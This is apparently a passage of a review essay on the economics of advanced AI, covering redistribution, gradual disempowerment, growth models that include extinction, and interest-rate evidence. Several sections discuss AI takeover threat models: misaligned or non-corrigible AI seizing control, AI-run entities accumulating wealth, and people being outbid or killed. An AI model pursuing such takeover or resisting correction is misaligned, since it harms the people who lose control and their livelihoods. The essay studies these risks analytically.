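Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling implies returns well above what savers require, although it leaves out obsolescence. Returns could plausibly stay high for many doublings, but Albrecht is right that they can't stay high forever if land or some other resource runs short. Capital's share of income might then stop rising at 60 or 70 per cent, which would still be a large change for anyone without capital.

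Albrecht also objects to taxing capital while people still earn much of their income from work. If savers require a 4 per cent return after tax and the government takes half, capital has to earn 8 per cent before tax. Investors therefore build fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. Trammell and Patel already concede that the tax would slow growth. Much of the dispute is about when to introduce it, because Albrecht's objection weakens as people earn less of their income from work, which is when the case for the tax is strongest.

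The economist Tom Holden argued that governments could equalise spending by taxing consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that this could equalise income after tax. A flat consumption tax wouldn't discourage saving if the revenue were paid out equally to everyone. But it would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrated among a few people.

### People as beneficiaries

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, is less concerned about inequality because he expects the economy to be very large. He describes it in an interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). Capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about a million watts per person. The human brain runs on 20 watts, so computers as efficient as the brain could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person. At $100 an hour each, working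 day and night, they would do about $44 billion worth of work per person every year.

Almost any redistribution would then make people rich. Governments already spend a large part of national income, about half in some countries. If output rose a hundredfold and they spent the same share, each person would receive a hundred times as much in benefits and services. Shulman imagines a typical person who could earn $500,000 a year by working but $100 million from a share of the income from land and natural resources, and voters in that position would readily choose the share.

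He also thinks redistribution would do less economic damage than it does today, because once natural resources are what limits the economy, governments can auction the right to use them without discouraging production. Trammell and Patel agree that such taxes are efficient but note that natural resources receive a small share of income, which may not rise much for a long time. If it doesn't, these taxes would raise most of their money only near the end of the boom, and people would need other income until then.

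Shulman doesn't expect customers' preference for human workers to preserve many jobs. A robot nanny could be available around the clock, know more about children than any person and never lose its temper. If incomes were roughly equal, parents who wanted a human nanny would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of care, and he doubts that most would. Restrepo is more inclined to think that hospitality and live performance could remain human work, mainly because they may be costly to automate and growth doesn't depend on them.

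Shulman's optimism applies mainly to democracies. Dictators have had some reason to restrain themselves because they needed people to pay taxes and serve in the army and police. If machines filled these roles and produced the revenue, people's safety would depend largely on their rulers' intentions. Robot police might obey one leader, or they might also answer to a parliament, and whichever arrangement came first could be hard to change. Emigration would give some protection, as long as rulers let people leave and other countries let them in.

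### What human ownership takes for granted

People keep the gains in these accounts only if several conditions hold. Some authors state them openly, while others build them into the model.

| Condition | Stated by | Left implicit by |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems serve the people who own them | Smith, Shulman | Restrepo, Trammell and Patel |
| States and courts still enforce people's claims | Trammell and Patel, Smith, Shulman | Restrepo |
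| No catastrophe kills the owners or destroys what they own | Shulman | Restrepo, Smith |

Smith writes that his argument assumes humans own AI, and that this might one day stop being true. Shulman names an AI takeover as one of the main risks of the transition. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make all investment decisions, but don't ask whether the advisers would remain loyal to their clients. In a comment on their essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that AI systems would more likely end up owning the capital.

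In Restrepo's model, each worker and each owner of computing power earns according to what they add to output, which presupposes that someone enforces contracts and property rights. He also lists policing and national security as likely essential work. His theorem implies that machines would eventually do most of this work, so the owners' claims would depend on whether machines enforced them.

Trammell and Patel hope for redistribution only "as long as democracy lasts". They suggest that people might keep political influence even after they are no longer needed for production, because many could still cause great destruction. Smith thinks it unlikely that a few AI owners with robot armies would overthrow governments.

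These models often assume that people survive. Albrecht acknowledges that he holds the number of workers fixed, which rules out starvation in his model. Restrepo also holds it constant, and mentions existential risks only as a problem that computing power might help to reduce. Trammell and Patel discuss large wars as shocks that could reset the distribution of wealth, but don't say how many owners would survive them. Shulman's economy would produce so much waste heat that it could make the Earth uninhabitable unless governments agreed on and enforced a limit.

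Keeping people as the economy's main consumers is also an assumption. Korinek, in the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, points out that an economy could be "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Its output would still grow, and no one could tell from GDP figures alone whether any people were left to share it.

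## The view that human ownership and survival cannot be assumed

Critics say that models in which people survive as owners and workers assume this outcome from the start. Some expect people to lose their share of wealth gradually while markets and courts work normally. Others expect governments to neglect people they no longer need, or AI systems to take over decisions that people's lives depend on.

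### Assumptions that may not carry over

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, the AI researcher who had objected to Trammell and Patel's essay, raised a similar objection to most economic writing about the post-takeoff world. He describes an economic model as a reduction of a complicated reality to about ten numbers and a few differential equations. He writes that the mathematics is usually right, so a model should be judged by whether the reduction keeps the important things. Economists chose their usual assumptions for an economy of people, and several may fail in one that includes advanced AI.

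The first assumption is that property is secure. In practice, a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or a company, so a model with stable ownership also assumes a government able and willing to enforce property rights.

Economists also tend to assume that people's preferences are stable and formed outside the economy. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change most of what the child wants, sometimes by manipulation and often just by explaining consequences. If AI could do this to adults, their spending would be poor evidence of what is good for them. Kulveit suggests that laws might have to protect adult minds as they now protect children's, and then models based on free choices by competent adults would no longer apply. One reader replied that liberal societies already restrict some things that hijack people's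 preferences, such as addictive products, and are still mostly liberal.

Finally, Kulveit, like Korinek, questions the assumption that only people consume. AI systems might own capital and spend the income on their own goals. They also blur the line between capital and labour, since people can own and copy them like machines, but they learn and make decisions like workers. Copying also weakens the hopeful argument from comparative advantage, because an AI system with two jobs to do can start a second copy instead of leaving one job to a person.

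A conclusion can therefore be correct within a model but of little use in practice. For example, a tax might keep wealth evenly divided among people, but that would matter much less if people owned only 5 per cent of the total. Kulveit illustrates the problem with a model that makes ten such assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If an error in any one of them would reverse the conclusion, the conclusion holds with a probability of 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't, because a government that could protect people's property would also be more likely to protect their minds. If all ten were right or wrong together, the probability would be 60 per cent.

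Some readers thought the criticism went too far. One argued that most of the objections to Trammell and Patel came down to two possibilities, that AI might be misaligned and that law, democracy or markets might break down, so the essay only needed a disclaimer that it assumes good alignment and surviving institutions. Kulveit answered that when the subject is distribution, it matters whom the AI is aligned with. He imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because people would be less reliable. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests the income. It does what its founder asked and breaks no law, but none of its income goes to people. If enough wealth ended up in such foundations, people could own almost nothing even though no AI system had disobeyed. The disclaimer would have to rule this out too, which a general statement about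 alignment doesn't do.

Another reader asked for an example of a model whose conclusion fails once AI systems consume, and pointed out that models of explosive growth or a falling labour share seem unaffected. This is a fair point, because the criticism applies mainly to conclusions about people's welfare, their wealth and the taxes that would help them. The economist Jakub Growiec generally agreed with Kulveit and explained the problem by saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so economists find it much easier to publish small changes to established ones.

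### How owners could lose their share

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that people could lose their economic position even if they owned all the capital at the start and the rule of law survived. His precedent is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed enormous investment, but the aristocracy still lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully.

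One reason is that the most profitable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, so industrialists who started with much less overtook the landowners. The landowners could in theory have bought a share of everything, but Millidge thinks this is hard even now. Index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in a boom goes to new ones, which often need little outside money and stay under their founders' control.

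Owners also find it hard to charge the full value of what they provide when they don't understand the business. A landowner knew roughly what a farm would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept more. AI systems could similarly keep and reinvest whatever their human investors failed to charge for. If each round of growth is so large that old wealth is negligible, and 1 per cent of the new wealth goes to newcomers each time, the original owners lose half their share in 69 rounds. If 10 per cent goes to newcomers, they lose half in about seven.

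Unequal growth rates have the same effect. Suppose people hold 90 per cent of all wealth and AI systems control the other 10 per cent. Human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and AI-controlled wealth by 30 per cent. After 20 years,

human share = (90 × 1.05^20) / (90 × 1.05^20 + 10 × 1.30^20) = 239 / (239 + 1,901) = 11%

This involves no theft or violence, and people are 2.7 times as rich as they were. The table varies the growth of human wealth and keeps the growth of AI-controlled wealth at 30 per cent.

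| Yearly growth of human wealth | Human share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 15% | 73% | 44% | 19% |
| 25% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If both kinds of wealth grew at the same rate, people would keep 90 per cent indefinitely. With the original gap, AI systems that started with 1 per cent instead of 10 would still overtake people, but after 22 years instead of 10.

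The gap could come from worse investments or from higher spending. If people also earned 30 per cent a year but reinvested only 5 points of it and spent the rest, their share would fall just as fast. The gap would narrow if shortages of land or energy reduced the return on AI-controlled wealth. That wealth can't grow by 30 per cent a year for long unless the whole economy eventually does too.

People could close the gap by owning the fast-growing assets themselves and reinvesting enough of the income. Taxing AI income could also help, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that disputes much of the critics' case, suggests that people could easily tax it at more than 50 per cent. In the example, if half of the yearly return on AI-controlled wealth went to people and they saved it, the human share would not fall below 60 per cent. With three-quarters transferred and saved, the share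 would stay at 90 per cent. The essay also proposes giving everyone a stake in the market and letting them spend only the income from it. That would protect living standards, but people who spent all the income would still own a shrinking share.

Millidge's precedent is weakest in explaining how AI systems would come to own anything. The industrialists were people with the legal right to own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no competitive pressure to give AI that right, because a person can let an AI system run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Millidge thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act independently of people. He expects them to appear anyway through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy, and he wants regulation to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their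 own costs.

He doesn't think losing economic power would necessarily make people poor or kill them. They might live far better than now for decades or centuries, but their long-term survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed for the resources people need. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of almost the opposite problem, a society in which today's owners become permanently entrenched. Both could happen if the rich kept their advantage over the poor while humans as a whole lost economic power to AI systems.

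### Governments that don't need their citizens

Taxes can protect people only if governments want to collect them and pass on the money. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments would have less reason to do so. Most governments today raise revenue from productive citizens, so they gain from building schools, roads and reliable courts. A government funded by oil gains much less from these, and ordinary people are often worse off in countries rich in natural resources than in countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

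Drago and Laine expect AI to put many more governments in that position. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Norway gets 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, educating people would no longer bring in revenue. Oil states still need some workers and soldiers, and they have to prepare for the oil to run out. A government funded by AI could replace those workers and soldiers with AI, and its source of revenue wouldn't run out.

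The record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, a democracy, has saved more than $300,000 per person in its oil fund.

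Drago and Laine attribute these differences to other constraints on rulers. Norway had a strong democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. In Oman, the threat of revolt gave the ruler a reason to spend on welfare, and Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that threat elsewhere. The comparison is a serious warning about autocracies, but it is weaker evidence about established democracies, where citizens who pay no taxes can still vote.

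The argument is mostly about poverty and lost freedom. When a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* remarked that it seemed to avoid the topic of extinction, the reply was that lesser catastrophes were enough to justify its recommendations.

### How one loss leads to another

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combines the economic and political arguments and adds a cultural one. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI could end this dependence by doing the work, enforcing the orders and spreading the ideas. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did what its users asked.

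The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, but AI systems direct most spending and people can no longer steer the economy. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains for human goods because other customers pay more. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible at the end of this process. Survival depends on whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute, and they describe how that could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

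They also argue that protecting people in one area can expose them in another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The tax in the wealth example would work this way, preserving the human share for as long as the government chose to keep paying.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Human labour may become worthless, but some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems little to save. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, strong reasons to listen, and few enough rivals to make a deal. The essay guesses that all people losing power despite well-aligned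 AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

Kulveit replied that formal power may stop giving its holders much control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. Government AI might likewise serve the state as an institution, with politicians approving whatever it proposed. If it served one politician personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship. A critic answered that English kings lost their powers mostly through rebellions and executions, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

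Another participant defended the point about investment by noting that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Share offerings such as the one Anthropic has planned would partly remove that obstacle, but private investors would already have received the early gains.

The counterargument is persuasive about the few people at the top, since critics haven't explained in detail how those people would lose control of AI that obeys them. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because people without capital would depend on the goodwill of those who had it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lost power.

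### Growth after an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the possibility of extinction inside a growth model. They define a takeover as AI making the most important decisions while people can no longer interfere, and they treat it as irreversible. Their estimate of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, uses four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

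Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all valuable work arrives within a given period, p₂ that it then takes over, and p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start. Finally, p₄ is the probability that an initially well-aligned AI isn't "corrigible", meaning that it won't correct its goals when they turn out to be mistaken. If p₁ is 80 per cent, p₂ 50 per cent and the other two 30 per cent each, the probability of doom is about 20 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and the model provides no way to estimate them.

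Growiec and Prettner assume that output will keep growing at its past rate of 1.75 per cent a year unless AI takes over, in which case they expect it to grow as fast as computing power, at 20 to 30 per cent a year. They tie fast growth to a takeover because managing firms, governing and commanding armies are also tasks, and if people kept doing them, their slow decisions would hold back everything else. This reasoning rules out the outcome in Restrepo and in Trammell and Patel, where people still own the machines that do nearly all the work. But owners might let AI make every decision and still be able to remove it, so the need for fast decisions doesn't by itself imply an irreversible takeover.

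After a takeover, people receive only what the AI allots them. Growiec and Prettner compare people's welfare in each scenario with what it would be without a takeover.

| Scenario | Growth | Whether people live | Welfare compared with no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and corrigible AI | Fast | Yes, indefinitely | Always better |
| AI that doesn't value people | Fast, but none of it for people | They die at once | Always worse |
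| A goal that omits something essential, such as oxygen | Fast | They die once the AI can do without it | Better only if that happens late enough |
| A goal that includes something lethal | Fast | They die at once or when the AI starts making it | Better only if that happens late enough |
| Growth with dangerous side effects that the AI ignores | Fast | The risk rises every year until they die out | Better only if the risk rises very slowly, if at all |
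| AI that stops working | Fast, then a collapse | Uncertain | Not calculated |

In the scenario with side effects, the hazard rate is a constant ε multiplied by the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at the minimum needed to survive, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is

√(π / (2 · ε · g))

where g is the growth rate. With ε at 0.001, people last 177 years on average if growth is 5 per cent a year and 72 years if it is 30 per cent.

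How late is late enough depends on how much people value becoming extremely rich. Growiec and Prettner use two standard descriptions of well-being. In the first, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it triples when consumption rises from 100 times the survival minimum to a million times. In the second, which they consider more realistic, well-being has an upper limit, and the same rise in consumption adds only 1 per cent. They then ask what risk would make people indifferent between the two worlds, assuming that growth after a takeover is 30 per cent and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year.

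| | Logarithmic well-being | Well-being with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | About 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | 42 years after takeover | 379 years after takeover |

The figures in the last column are too strict. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the survival minimum, and their published numbers follow only if people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. If people start at 47 times the minimum, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises to about 1.2 per cent and the earliest acceptable date falls to 149 years. People would still reject most of the gambles that AI experts describe, but the acceptable risk is about a thousand times the published figure.

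An AI that cares about people still has to decide how to weigh their interests against each other, and Growiec and Prettner show that this choice could matter enormously. An AI that maximises total well-being might create a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. One that cares only about the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount, so private fortunes would mean little. One that maximises average well-being would have a reason to keep the population small, through birth control or by killing people.

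## When catastrophe strikes and whom it spares

Anyone who adds a catastrophe to a growth model has to assume when it happens and what it destroys. An engineered virus could kill people and leave data centres running, while a war over chip factories could destroy the machines and spare most people. Either could happen while AI research is still speeding up, or long after machines have taken over nearly all the work. Growiec and Prettner assume extinction comes at the moment of an AI takeover or later. Other economists place the risk on the day people adopt advanced AI, spread it over the years they use it, or attach it to each new technology. Their advice on whether to speed up, slow down or stop depends heavily on this choice.

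### Growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should let AI run if it makes them richer but might kill everyone. Suppose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while AI runs, and each year brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones says that he made the risk figure up. After T years,

consumption = e^(0.10 · T) times its starting level

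chance of survival = e^(−0.01 · T)

If people are still alive after 40 years, they consume about 55 times (e^4) as much as at the start. The chance that they are still alive is about two in three (e^(−0.4)).

To compare the gain with the risk, Jones uses the value that Americans put on their own lives. A typical estimate is $250,000 for a year of life, about six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as

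yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. At the start, the left side is 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent, which is less than 10 per cent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume in it. They should stop once it is worth ten times their consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

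| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end (start = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic well-being) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the left side starts at 12 per cent, and people should switch the AI off at once whatever the value of γ.

Most of the benefit from the large gamble in the first row comes early. In the model's units, well-being starts at 6 and rises with the logarithm of consumption. Well-being multiplied by the chance of survival is 6.55 after 20 years, 6.70 after 40 and 6.59 after 60. Stopping after 20 years instead of 40 would bring nearly four-fifths of the possible gain and cut the total risk from 33 per cent to 18.

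With γ at 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Well-being is 6 today and stays below 7 however much consumption grows, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because a value of 1 or less would justify almost any risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

He also points out that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the stopping point is about $63,000 of consumption a year. Someone who already consumes more would refuse to start, while someone with $20,000 would continue until their consumption had tripled, at a total risk of about 11 per cent. But the formula is unreliable for the very poor. It gives a well-being of zero, the same as being dead, at about $5,700 a year, and a large part of humanity lives on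 less.

### A single risk at the start

In Jones's second model, all the danger comes on the day people adopt AI. Either everyone dies at once, or AI is safe from then on and consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, and repeats the calculation for an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considers the case where AI reduces the ordinary death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

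| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, longer life matters far more than wealth. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because they add more of what extinction takes away. Jones discounts future well-being at 2 per cent a year, of which 1 point is the ordinary death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which makes a constant stream of well-being worth a third more. That gain is a quarter of the new total, so people would accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction to get it. Longer life alone therefore accounts for 25 points of the 27 or 29 per cent.

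Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones lowers the discount rate, excluding the part due to mortality, from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too.

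This result, the most surprising in the paper, compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that people might do better to wait until the risk is lower, and his equations can also give the value of waiting. With γ at 2 and no change in lifespan, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from 4 per cent to below about 2.9 per cent. If AI would double lifespans, people would accept a 20 per cent risk rather than never have AI, but they would still do better to wait ten years if that reduced the risk to below about 17 per cent. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends on there being little to learn from waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, a blog post, adds pauses to Jones's model and, after the correction of an error in its code, finds that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

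### Paying to reduce the risk

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI. The danger is again a single event, but it comes at the end of a ten-year period in which people can spend money to make it less likely.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per head of about $85,000. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

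How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money can remove. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent without any spending, and at most half of that risk can be removed. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the overall risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

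| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

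The spending falls if the danger is further away, because people can spread the cost over more years. Only the last row includes future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if governments give no special weight to the distant future.

The effectiveness of the spending is the least well-supported input, because there is no record of what it costs to make human extinction less likely. Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the draws and zero in about a third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's publication, that "the right number is way bigger than anything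 we're spending now."

The comparison with Covid also depends on whether anyone survives the catastrophe. Any one person faces the same risk of death from a pandemic that is certain to kill 1 per cent of people as from a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones notes in the earlier paper that the two cases are therefore equivalent in his formulas, although many people feel that extinction is worse. One reason to agree with them is that the survivors of a pandemic can have children and rebuild, so counting later generations adds much more to the harm from extinction.

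### Risk per year and risk per step

Jones's calculations assume that a world without AI is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), starts from a world that is already dangerous because of technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. It distinguishes "state risk", which people face every year they spend at a given level of technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing new technology.

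Suppose a dangerous period lasts 40 years, with a state risk of 1 per cent a year, and the world is safe afterwards. The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If people pass through the same stages of technology in 20 years, the total falls to 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent. Stopping halfway is the worst choice, because the danger then never ends, and the total risk reaches 63 per cent after 100 years and more than 99 per cent after 500.

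Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that if technology never makes the world safer, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make it more likely. They illustrate the danger of stopping by imagining a return to the world of 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

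If the danger comes from each step instead, speed makes no difference to the total risk. Forty inventions, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, carry a total risk of 33 per cent whether they take 40 years or 20. Stopping does help in this case, because people avoid the risk from inventions they haven't made yet.

Getting through a dangerous period faster helps only if safety follows. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people who assert this usually give little argument for it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to provide one. In their model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety. In the version they simulate, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk if people consume everything they can, but halves it if people keep their consumption the same and spend all the gains on safety.

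Poor societies choose consumption over safety, but as they grow richer they increasingly choose safety, because another dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to protect. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1.

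A high γ has opposite implications in the two models. In Jones's, a γ of 2 or 3 is a reason to stop AI early, because extra wealth isn't worth much risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a γ above 1 makes growth lead to safety, because people who care less about extra wealth will spend it on protection. The results differ because Jones assumes that the danger ends when people stop using AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the existing dangers remain.

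In one simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so even a modest amount of extra danger from going faster would cancel the benefit.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state one such danger themselves. Their result for state risk applies to a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects safety speeds up together. Suppose that technology raises the yearly risk by 2 per cent a year, while new laws and institutions reduce it by 3 per cent a year at their own pace. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent, it slowly declines, and the total risk over all future time is about 10 per cent. If technology speeds up and raises the yearly risk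 by 4 per cent a year, while institutions still reduce it by only 3 per cent, the yearly risk grows and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A software-only explosion could easily be unbalanced in this way, because AI would improve much faster than legislatures or inspection agencies.

Wealth also takes time to change people's priorities. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft of the argument, asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. A takeoff that lasts a few months would leave little time to spend its gains on safety. The model also assumes that one planner chooses the best policy for everyone, whereas competing companies and states might each spend too little on safety.

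Going faster can also make each step more dangerous. Developers in a hurry might test a new system for a week instead of a year, or release several before anyone understands the first. According to a condition quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. For example, if the yearly risk rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, but the same inventions take half as many years, so their combined risk doubles.

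The next table combines both kinds of risk in a new calculation. At today's pace, the total risk over the dangerous period is 33 per cent. Three-quarters of that risk comes from time spent in the period and one-quarter from new inventions. The yearly risk from inventions rises with the square of the pace.

| Pace of progress, relative to today | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stopped | certain in the end |
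| Half | 48% |
| The same | 33% |
| 1.7 times | 29% |
| 4 times | 38% |
| 10 times | 64% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. The table fits that conclusion, since the safest pace is faster than today's. But it also shows that a case for going somewhat faster does not justify a takeoff at ten times the present pace. The safest pace depends on how much haste adds to the danger, which is an assumption in this calculation.

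### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expect AI to bring either riches or extinction, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise before either happens. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them later, and those who expect to be dead have no reason to save. Lenders would therefore demand a higher rate in both cases.

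The standard formula, with a term for extinction, is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2 per cent, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if people expect growth of 10 per cent instead, or if they still expect growth of 2 per cent but also an extinction risk of 8 per cent a year. A high rate could therefore mean that people expect either rapid growth or a high risk of extinction, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

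In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within that time, or financial markets are badly wrong about it.

How strong this evidence is depends on what probability one wants to test. Suppose investors think there is some chance that, 30 years from now, everyone will be either dead or so rich that a loan repayment is worth almost nothing to them. If the rate would otherwise be 3 per cent, the same formula gives

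| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth within 30 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.7% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think such a change is nearly certain. But they are only weak evidence against a 10 or even 25 per cent chance, because a chance of that size would move long-term rates by less than a percentage point, and many other things can do the same.

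The result also depends on whom the catastrophe spares. If people expected to survive but become poorer, they would value savings more, and interest rates would fall. With consumption expected to shrink by 2 per cent a year, the formula gives a rate of −1 per cent. If people expected to survive but lose their property, savings would be as useless to them as if they had died, so rates would rise.

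Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) complicates the test by arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI let people buy something that no money can buy today, such as decades of extra life, they might save more to afford it, which would hold interest rates down. People who fear extinction may also be reluctant to borrow and spend, since they will have to repay the debt if they are wrong.

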